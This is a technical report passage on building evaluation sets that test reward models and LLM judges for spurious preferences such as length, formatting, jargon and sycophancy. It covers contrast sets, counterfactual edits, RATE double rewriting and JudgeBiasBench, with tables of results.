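**Relabelling a sample.** Judges who cannot see the original vote should rejudge some pairs from both groups, checking facts as they go. Their rate of agreement with the labels is the accuracy that careful people reach on each group. This human ceiling is a fairer standard for a reward model than 100%. If the judges decide that the longer response in a reversed pair is better, the pair belongs in the aligned group. The students in *Chatbot Arena* needed three to five minutes per pair, so one judge would take 10 to 17 hours to label a hundred pairs from each group.

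A vote can be right even when judges disagree with it. LMArena voters write their own prompts and know whether they wanted a brief answer, while a judge has to guess. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Experts can also disagree with each other as much as they do with the original voters. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers rejudged 470 coding comparisons. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time and with each other 83.2% of the time. Dropping pairs on which the judges split is safer than letting one of them settle the label.

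**Keeping only strong majorities.** Where several people have judged each pair, a developer can require them to agree. In the worked example, taking the majority of three independent judgements would reduce the mislabelled share of the reversed group from 29% to 13%. Requiring all three to agree would reduce it to about 1% but discard 38% of the pairs. Real judgements are less independent, because annotators can share a liking for long answers. The surviving pairs will also tend to be easy ones.

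*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a suitable source, with three to five annotators per pair. It kept the three judgements that agreed most and removed pairs on which even those differed widely. Agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among three annotators picked at random, because the selection removed dissenters.

This remedy isn't possible with the votes behind Arena-StyleConflict, because each record is a single vote and, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Removing careless voters is also difficult. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that an apathetic vote often looks the same as an arbitrary choice between two close answers.

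Reversed pairs may come from different kinds of prompts than aligned pairs do. If many of the reversed pairs come from prompts that ask for a single fact, a reward model that is poor at checking facts will score badly on them even if it ignores length. To match on topic and difficulty, the developer can pick, for each reversed pair, an aligned pair from the same category with a similar length ratio. The LMArena records have tags for categories such as mathematics and creative writing.

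The gap in strength between the two language models in a contest should also be about the same in the aligned and reversed groups. In a blog analysis of the same LMArena votes, Andy Liu (2026) fitted a logistic regression to predict the winner from 11 style features. Word count was the strongest predictor, but its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in contests between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. Much of the apparent preference for length therefore seems to arise because stronger models write more. Without matching, the aligned group will probably contain more one-sided contests, which are easier to judge.

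A test for one bias also needs to control for other features. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sampled human preference pairs to test for biases other than length, it excluded any pair in which the rejected response was more than twice as long as the chosen one.

BiasReducer's edits raised the five models' mean score on Arena-StyleConflict to 50.8%. But without results on an aligned group, made up of pairs that follow the training correlation, we can't tell how much of this gain comes from better judgement and how much from a new preference for brevity. Liu and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs to two percentage points, which offers some protection against such a preference. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which two ways of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer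 response.

The two published splits follow little of this advice:

| | Arena-StyleConflict | HH-RLHF length split |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled a sample | Not reported | Not reported |
| Required a strong majority | No, one vote per pair | Not reported |
| Matched aligned and reversed pairs | No aligned group | Not reported |
| Reported the aligned group | No | Yes |
| Minimum length ratio | 1.3 | None |

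Very low scores on both are still useful warnings. A perfect reward model would score 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict only if two thirds of the votes were wrong. Small differences are much harder to interpret, because a score of 65% could come from a good reward model tested on bad labels or a mediocre one tested on good labels.

This weakness also affects Waterbirds, an image benchmark for studying spurious correlations, which contains mislabelled examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes label errors concentrated in minority groups as a challenge that earlier work had overlooked.

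### Features and comparisons that selection cannot supply

Selection works for length and formatting because ordinary responses often differ in both. In MultiPref, formatting was the less common difference, yet responses still differed in it in 26.4% of judgements. Selection would yield few pairs for rare features. Andy Liu's analysis used 98,000 LMArena votes. If one response in a thousand contained triple spaces, only about 200 of those votes would compare a response that had them with one that didn't. Perhaps half of those pairs would be reversed, and filtering by language, turns and code would remove many of them. A habit that a policy develops only while training against the reward model might not appear in existing preferences at all.

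Selected pairs also differ in more than the feature under test. The two responses usually come from different language models, so the longer one may also be more confident, cover different points or contain a mistake. If a reward model prefers the longer response, the developer learns that the model and the voter disagreed, but not whether length caused the disagreement. Matching and regression can account for measured differences, but isolating a single feature requires rewriting a response so that only that feature changes.

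## Editing examples by hand: contrast sets and counterfactual augmentation

An editor can make a pair in which the worse response is longer instead of searching for one. The simplest way is to change a few words in a good response so that it is no longer good, while keeping its length and format the same. Researchers developed this kind of editing for sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, then applied it to reward models.

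### Two ways of editing

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews labelled positive or negative. They told the workers to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews. After rejecting about 2% of the revisions, the researchers kept one per review, leaving 1,707 revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

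Workers also revised examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose sentence pairs are each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. After a separate group checked the results, about 9% of the data was discarded, leaving 6,664 revised pairs for training and 1,600 for testing. The original and revised examples together are called counterfactually augmented data.

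Contrast sets are only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, listed the abilities it was supposed to test. They then took examples from its test set and made small changes that usually altered the correct answer. For a history passage, they might swap two dates so that a different event came first. Small edits preserve any misleading clues in the original. The experts worked without looking at a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the set to that model's mistakes. They covered ten datasets with 150 to 994 edited examples each, and most edits took one to three minutes.

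### Why a small edit breaks a correlation

*SALAD* (2025) reprints a human edit of a short negative review that begins "Long, boring, blasphemous" and ends with the writer glad to see the credits. The editor made the review positive by changing "boring" to "fascinating", "blasphemous" to "soulful" and "glad" to "sad", but left "Long" unchanged.

Suppose that "long" appears in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews, and that editors reverse the sentiment of all 80 without touching the word:

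| Reviews containing "long" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60 | 20 |
| Edited versions | 20 | 60 |
| Both together | 80 | 80 |

A model that treats "long" as a sign of a negative review would classify 75% of the originals correctly, but only 25% of the edited versions. When the two sets are combined, the word no longer predicts the label, so a model trained on both wouldn't learn to rely on it. The same is true of every other feature the editors leave unchanged, including those nobody has thought of, so this method doesn't require a complete list of confounders.

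Kaushik and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that weighs individual words, on the original reviews. It treated "horror" and "script" as signs of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews but only 51.0% on edited ones. After training on both original and edited reviews, it no longer relied on those words and scored 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the edited ones.

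Larger models lost less accuracy. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, fell from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones. On SNLI, however, it fell from 72.2% to 39.7% on examples whose premise workers had rewritten.

### Accuracy and consistency

Gardner and colleagues report accuracy on the edited examples and a stricter measure, contrast consistency. A contrast set counts as correct only if the model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency is the share of sets that pass. Here are six of their ten datasets:

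| Dataset and task | Edited examples | Score on originals | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for or against a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions about numbers and order in a passage | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
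| NLVR2, statements about two photographs | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English, which word a prepositional phrase modifies | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

All figures except the number of examples are percentages, though DROP's first two scores give partial credit. Consistency is hard to compare across datasets because larger sets are harder to pass. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each example right would pass 64% of sets of two but only 33% of sets of five.

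Each IMDb set pairs an original review with an edited version that has the opposite label. The model got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions wrong, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the sets. Because the two error rates add up to 22.0%, it almost never got both versions wrong. When it got only one wrong, it gave both the same label, so the edits failed to change its answer for about 22% of the reviews.

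The edited examples might simply have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four datasets, with nobody tested on examples they had edited. Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, which tests whether readers can apply background knowledge to new situations. They fell by 6.8 on Quoref, which tests whether readers can work out who or what a phrase refers to. The model lost 15.1 points on Quoref, so added difficulty could explain some of that drop but very little of the drop on IMDb.

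These models are now old, but contrast sets are still in use. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) includes them in its survey of robustness benchmarks for testing language models against the EU's AI Act. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, on the DROP contrast set, where its consistency was 53.5%. They also tested it on CondaQA, a set of questions about negation with hand-edited passages. It answered 72.4% of the original questions correctly but got every version right in 45.9% of sets, compared with 81.6% for people. These scores don't show how the much stronger models released since then would do.

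Gill and colleagues also found that contrast sets written by a language model were generally easier than those written by people. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) suggests the same may be true of sets written by GPT-4o.

### Editing a preference pair

In a preference pair, an edit has to change which response is better. Suppose that someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Response A is long, correct and helpful. Response B is short and correct but leaves out part of the explanation, so A is better. An editor now changes "lower pressure" to "higher pressure" throughout A. The new response, A′, has the same length, format and tone as A, but its explanation is wrong, so B is better than A′. These three responses give three comparisons:

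| Comparison | Better response | Longer response | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | aligned |
| A′ and B | B | A′ | reversed |
| A and A′ | A | neither | matched for length |

A reward model passes the set only if it scores A above B and B above A′. A model that scores responses only by length would get the aligned pair right and the reversed pair wrong, so it would fail.

The matched pair helps to explain a failure. Subtracting both sides from r(A) shows that the reward model gets the reversed pair right only if

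r(A) − r(A′) > r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the penalty for the error, and the right side is A's original advantage over B. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.4 for A′. The reward model deducts 0.6 points for the error, which is too little to cancel A's advantage of 1.5. If A′ had also scored 2.0, the model would have failed to detect the error, and there would be no reason to blame length. Pairs selected from existing votes can't distinguish between these two explanations.

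Some of A's advantage is deserved because A explained more than B. The edit preserves A's length, formatting and confidence, so the pair may reverse the training correlations for all three. This stops a reward model from passing by relying on a correlated feature, which was Lamparth and colleagues' concern, but a failure then doesn't show which feature caused it. To isolate length, B would have to match A in the other features.

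The instructions from the earlier work need only a few additions:

1. Start with a pair in which the better response has more of the confounder and the worse one is still acceptable.
2. Make the smallest change that turns the better response into the worse one. Keep the word count nearly the same, and leave headings, lists and tone alone.
3. Don't look at any reward model's scores while editing.
4. Record the kind of error introduced, such as a wrong number, a reversed cause or an ignored instruction.
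5. Ask people who haven't seen the intended label to judge all three comparisons, and drop the sets on which they disagree with it.

The last step matters because a thorough answer with a small error may be no worse than a thin answer, and an editor who has just inserted the error is likely to overestimate its importance.

### Swapping prompts: Contrast Instructions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of contrast sets to reward models in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, but replaced hand editing with an automatic search. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in additive colour models, and the other asks for those in subtractive models. The correct response to each prompt is therefore wrong for the other.

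Comparing the same two responses under each of their prompts reverses confounders without changing a word of either response. If the responses differ in length, the longer one is the better answer to its own prompt and the worse answer to the other, which gives one aligned pair and one reversed pair. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly one of the two pairs right, whatever feature it relied on.

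Shen and colleagues drew their prompts from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They kept pairs of prompts whose similarity, according to a model that compares sentence meanings, was between 0.75 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. They then trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and measured how often each one scored the correct response to a prompt above the response borrowed from the other prompt:

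| | Contrast Instructions | Ordinary held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| With two general methods for improving consistency | 57.3% | 75.9% |
| After training on pairs in the Contrast Instructions format | 64.2% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | not reported |

The standard model did little better than chance (50%). Its ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem and barely rose when the problem became less severe. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote, scored 83% on 100 examples. Probably some borrowed responses were acceptable answers or some differences between prompts were hard to spot, so 83% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

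A second measure is how often the reward model scores a response higher with its own prompt than with the other one. The standard model did this 49.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people. This result is less worrying, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train a model to make its scores comparable between prompts.

Shen and colleagues also trained one policy against a standard reward model and another against a reward model whose training data included pairs in the Contrast Instructions format. Human raters gave the second policy's answers higher average usefulness scores, 57.8% against 50.9%, but found almost no difference in relevance or factual accuracy. With only one policy of each kind, this is modest evidence that fixing the fault in a reward model improves the policy trained against it.

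### Polished but wrong answers: LLMBar

LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers a response that follows the instruction over one that only looks better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues used four methods to build the 319 pairs in its adversarial part (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4 with a plain prompt and of two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from language models.

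| Source of the worse response | Pairs | Reward model, LLM labels | Reward model, human labels | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger writer's answer to a similar instruction | 134 | 17.9% | 38.1% | 64.2% |
| ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered | 92 | 20.7% | 30.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4's attempt at a good-looking but unhelpful answer | 47 | 59.6% | 51.1% | 76.6% |
| Pairs constructed by the researchers | 46 | 26.1% | 32.6% | 75.0% |
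| Mean of the four | 319 | 31.1% | 38.0% | 73.1% |

On the 100 LLMBar pairs that are more natural, the two reward models scored 68.0% and 70.0%. The adversarial labels seem reliable, since two experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs. A better prompt raised GPT-4's mean score on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the RewardBench benchmark has since tested many newer reward models on the same pairs.

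Only 46 of the pairs are entirely handmade, although the researchers checked every pair and modified some. Before that, they discarded any candidate pair that most of their ChatGPT-based judges got right. Gardner and colleagues advise against this kind of filtering because it fills a test with one model's mistakes. A reward model that guessed at random would still be expected to score 50% on the filtered pairs, so scores of 31% and 38% show a preference for the worse responses. The same reward models would probably make this mistake less often on unfiltered pairs.

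LLMBar also doesn't hold length or format fixed, so a stronger writer's answer may be longer, more fluent and better organised at once. A low score shows that something about the worse responses misleads the reward model, but a developer would need more controlled pairs to find out what.

### Objections to edited examples

The best-known criticism is that training on edited examples often doesn't help. Kaushik and colleagues had found that BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on a mixture of original and edited film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no such benefit for natural language inference. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did about equally well on MNLI whether it was trained on 8,300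 original and edited examples or on 8,300 ordinary ones. The set with edits had less variety because an edited example repeats most of its original. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Later results are also mixed. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from looser rewrites than from minimal human edits in some settings. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that machine-written counterfactuals generally made models more robust on SIB200, a multilingual classification dataset. These results don't weaken the case for using edited examples as a test, where the goal is to expose a fault and variety matters less. Huang and colleagues still recommend them for that purpose.

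Another objection is that editors change only a few kinds of feature, which can damage training, as Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose two features, u and v, both genuinely determine the label, but editors always flip the label by changing u. Each value of v then appears equally often with both labels, just as "long" did, so the model learns to ignore v as well. In their simplified linear model, editing does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

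They found the same effect in practice. RoBERTa models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on edits that replaced single words. Models trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 75.2% on those replacements.

A test with a narrow range of edits can miss faults in a reward model. If every edit to a response changes a number, for example, a model could pass while overlooking missing steps and reversed causes. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none. Reporting results by type of edit at least lets readers see what was tested. On DROP, their model scored 67.5% on questions with an added reasoning step and 47.3% on those with reordered events.

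Editors can also introduce patterns. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. In SNLI, words such as "not" already tended to appear in examples labeled as contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edited examples strengthened this association. On examples that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

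A reward model can't learn such habits from a test it never trains on, but it may already react to them. If every edited response is the worse one and editing tends to leave awkward phrasing, a reward model that penalizes awkward phrasing will pass the test without detecting the errors. Of the three objections, only this one can make a test score misleadingly high.

To avoid measuring a reward model's reaction to editing itself, developers can edit in both directions, repairing some bad responses as well as spoiling good ones. They can also add control edits, which change about as many words without making the response better or worse. CondaQA already includes paraphrases that preserve the original passage's meaning. If harmless paraphrases lower the model's scores as much as factual errors do, the test is measuring the model's reaction to editing.

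## Rewriting one attribute of a response with a language model

Editing by hand works well for mistakes that a few words can introduce, such as a wrong date. But changing a response's length, jargon or flattery means rewriting most of the text, which a language model can do much faster than a person. The instruction can be very short. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else".

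The aim is to produce a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute. If the versions differed only in length and a reward model scored the longer one higher, length would be the only possible cause. In practice, the language model usually changes something else too.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

One answer in ELI5, a collection of explanations from an internet forum, begins in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". When GPT-4o lengthened the answer, it also corrected the capitalization and sentence structure, and the reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, it kept the corrections and the reward fell only to 0.147, so most of the rise came from something other than length.

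This is one of eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print with their rewrites and their scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model. Between each original and its rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. Between the rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite, the longer version scores higher five times out of eight, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but they show how easily the effect of tidying can be mistaken for length bias.

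Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses in a dataset would be no better than using rewrites, because the two groups differ in more than length.

### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Let w be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Write y(1) and y(0) for ideal versions of the response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. The goal is the average treatment effect, the mean change in reward from adding the attribute:

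ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

Nobody can observe both ideal versions, so RATE uses two imperfect ones. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. The method has three steps:

1. Rewrite each response to switch the attribute.
2. Rewrite the result to switch the attribute back.
3. Subtract the score of the rewritten version without the attribute from the score of the rewritten version with it. The original's score plays no part.

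For a response that starts without the attribute, the difference is

δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for a response that starts with it,

δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

Averaging δ over all the responses estimates the average treatment effect (ATE). Averaging over only the responses that started with the attribute, or only those that started without it, estimates the effect for that group. The effects can differ between the two groups. For example, making a short answer longer may raise its reward by more than making a long answer shorter lowers it.

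The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes come from the same distribution whichever way the attribute moves. The other is that these changes add to the reward separately from everything else, so that

r = a(w, z) + b(ξ)

where z stands for features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and ξ for features that it may alter, such as spelling. For a response that starts without the attribute, the expected difference is

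a(1, z) + E[b(ξ₁)] − a(0, z) − E[b(ξ₂)]

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the states of those alterable features after the first and second rewrites. They have the same distribution, so the two b terms cancel and leave a(1, z) − a(0, z), the effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the second b term would come from the original response and would not cancel.

In an invented example, a reward model gives every response 1.0 for content, adds 0.3 if it is long, and deducts 0.5 if it has typos. The original responses have typos, which the rewriting model always corrects.

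| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts short | 0.5 | 1.3 (long) | 1.0 (short) | 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |
| Starts long | 0.8 | 1.0 (short) | 1.3 (long) | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |

RATE recovers the true effect of 0.3 in both rows. When half the originals are short, the single-rewrite estimate also averages 0.3, because its errors happen to cancel. When 80% are short, it averages 0.6.

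### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose the rewriting model also adds headings whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one, and the reward model gives 0.2 for headings. RATE would then estimate the effect of length as 0.5, which wrongly includes the 0.2 for headings. Changing the headings along with the length breaks the first assumption, and a third or fourth rewrite would not correct the estimate.

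Some evidence suggests that errors do depend on the direction of the rewrite. *RewardExplainer* had two language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10. With a plain instruction, rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38 from one grader and 9.44 from the other, while rewrites that removed an attribute averaged 7.97 and 8.43. If a removal leaves traces of the attribute, the two versions are too similar and RATE will underestimate the effect.

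Errors can also build up across rewrites. If each rewrite adds a little polish, the second version will be more polished than the first. RATE would then underestimate the effect for responses that start without the attribute and overestimate it for those that start with it. Using originals of both kinds helps balance these errors.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on attributes that should have no effect. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how the opening vowel affected scores from a public reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. In one example with typos in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Using a single rewrite, one would estimate that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while the RATE estimate is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and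 the simple comparison of averages became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length. As the share of positive reviews that were long varied from 50% to 100%, the simple comparison's estimate changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but RATE's estimate hardly changed. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, where the true effect is unknown but should stay constant as helpful answers become more complex. RATE's estimate was again the most stable.

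These results suggest that the method handles errors GPT-4o makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. They are weaker evidence that it handles errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. The classifier test does involve lengthening, but headings and extra facts that would affect a reward model's score may not affect a sentiment classifier's output.

On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, but this conclusion is too broad, because RM-Bench Hard pairs a correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one and reward models still often choose the wrong one. A small average effect of length would still help explain why length bias can look so severe in selected pairs, which differ in many ways at once.

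### Comparing reward models with people

Earlier, this report used reward models' choices on rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues as a guide to choosing features. The researchers built those pairs with RATE's double rewrite, using 100 queries each for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote a response to each query, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the same feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

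The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 research questions written by people and generated 22 more. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, scored the pairs, and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them. Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

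Let Rᵢ be the version of response i with less of the feature, Rᵢ′ the version with more, and Δsᵢ = r(xᵢ, Rᵢ′) − r(xᵢ, Rᵢ). The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred Rᵢ′ and 0 if most preferred Rᵢ. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority disagree:

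Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

As the sycophancy results mentioned earlier show, miscalibration can be high even when reward models and people have similar skews.

The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%. It was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure (12.6% by a second figure in the paper). The language-model judges did worst on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

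These percentages are easier to interpret alongside the disagreement expected by chance. Reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. The observed figure is slightly higher, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon people would accept. For structure, unrelated choices would have produced only about 19% disagreement, because both reward models and people nearly always preferred the structured version. The low disagreement on structure is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

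The human labels are also uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the rate of 71.9% for length implies that only about 16% of those votes were unanimous. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, although these judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the judges for that attribute were three of the researchers, who knew the experiment's purpose.

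Some pairs probably differed in more than the intended feature. In the printed example, the vague answer is organized as labelled points, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is continuous prose. A reward model that preferred the vague answer may have been responding to its structure. The instruction for removing vagueness also includes a request for more depth on one aspect of the topic, so it is not the exact reverse of the instruction for adding vagueness. The published prompt for removing structure repeats the sycophancy prompt word for word, probably through a copying error, and needs replacing before reuse.

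### Turning sensitivity into reversed pairs

A rewritten pair shows whether a reward model reacts to a feature. It becomes a reversed pair only once someone has established that the version with more of the feature is worse. Otherwise, the reward model might be correct to prefer that version.

Sensitivity also doesn't guarantee mistakes, since a difference in quality may still outweigh the feature.

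People can label the rewritten pairs, but how many become reversed pairs depends on the feature. People preferred the plainer version in about 72 of the 91 jargon pairs with a clear majority, and these would become reversed pairs, compared with only about 10 of the 95 structure pairs. Requiring unanimous votes would leave at most 29 jargon pairs.

Starting from an answer known to be wrong avoids this loss. PreferenceHack, a benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), pairs correct answers with incorrect ones that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, more formatted or more positive. Each of its three text-only sets has 920 test pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 92.4% of the positivity pairs, 48.0% of the format pairs and 3.9% of the length pairs. A score as low as 3.9% is a reason to check the pairs as well as the judge, because GPT-4o-mini may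 have corrected some errors while adding text.

A label can also carry over from an existing preference pair. In DynaCF, Liu and colleagues remove formatting, verbosity or a distinctive tone from the response that people chose and leave the rejected one unchanged. If the rewrite preserves the content, the chosen response should still be better. The pair is reversed if the rejected response now has more of the removed feature. This method keeps any errors in the original labels, and it fails where people chose a response partly for its clear layout.

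The remaining option is to lower the quality of the version that has more of the feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language models to degrade a chosen aspect of quality while changing as little else as possible. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each good response: a longer one, a shortened copy of the longer one, and a longer one that strayed from the question. An ordinary reward model scored the long on-topic version above the long off-topic one only 50.0% of the time. Both versions are long, so this comparison tests relevance alone. Pairing the short on-topic version with the long off-topic one would reverse the pair for length, because the better response would be the shorter one.

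### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, rewrites both responses in a human preference pair so that style and quality point in opposite directions. It covers 12 biases in four groups:

- **Superficial quality:** length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail
- **Context:** a claim that most people prefer one response, and a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first
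- **Presentation:** the order of the responses
- **Diversity:** statements of gender and of race

The context and presentation tests apply only to judges that receive both responses at once. The other nine tests also apply to reward models that score each response separately.

The test set started with 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference for each bias. For superficial quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed or weakened the feature in the better response and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, a statement of identity, like those Kumar and colleagues tested, was added before the better response. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the responses in each altered pair, and the pair was kept only if the model's choice matched the original human label. This left 3,004 of the 4,500 pairs that apply to reward models, with counts per bias ranging from 291 for length to 397 for emotional tone.

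An example from a related training set shows why filtering matters. A user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the chosen reply agreed and asked for a topic. When the language model added attractive formatting to the rejected reply, it also turned the reply into a useful guide to debating. The rejected reply was now better than the chosen one, so the filter removed the pair.

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

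BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the change)

The table gives results for seven reward models. The accuracies after the change are calculated from the paper's counts of judgements that switched in each direction. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are sensitivity rates.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | All nine biases | Length | Formatting | Race |
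|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 78.0 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 24.0 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 79.8 | 68.7 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 50.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 68.9 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 39.3 |
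| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 80.3 | 67.4 | 25.0 | 30.8 | 40.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.3 | 64.0 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

A model's accuracy before the change does not reliably predict its sensitivity to the change. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy before the change, but the second was twice as sensitive. Formatting was a serious problem for every model, while citations of authority rarely changed a correct judgement (3.5% to 12.4%).

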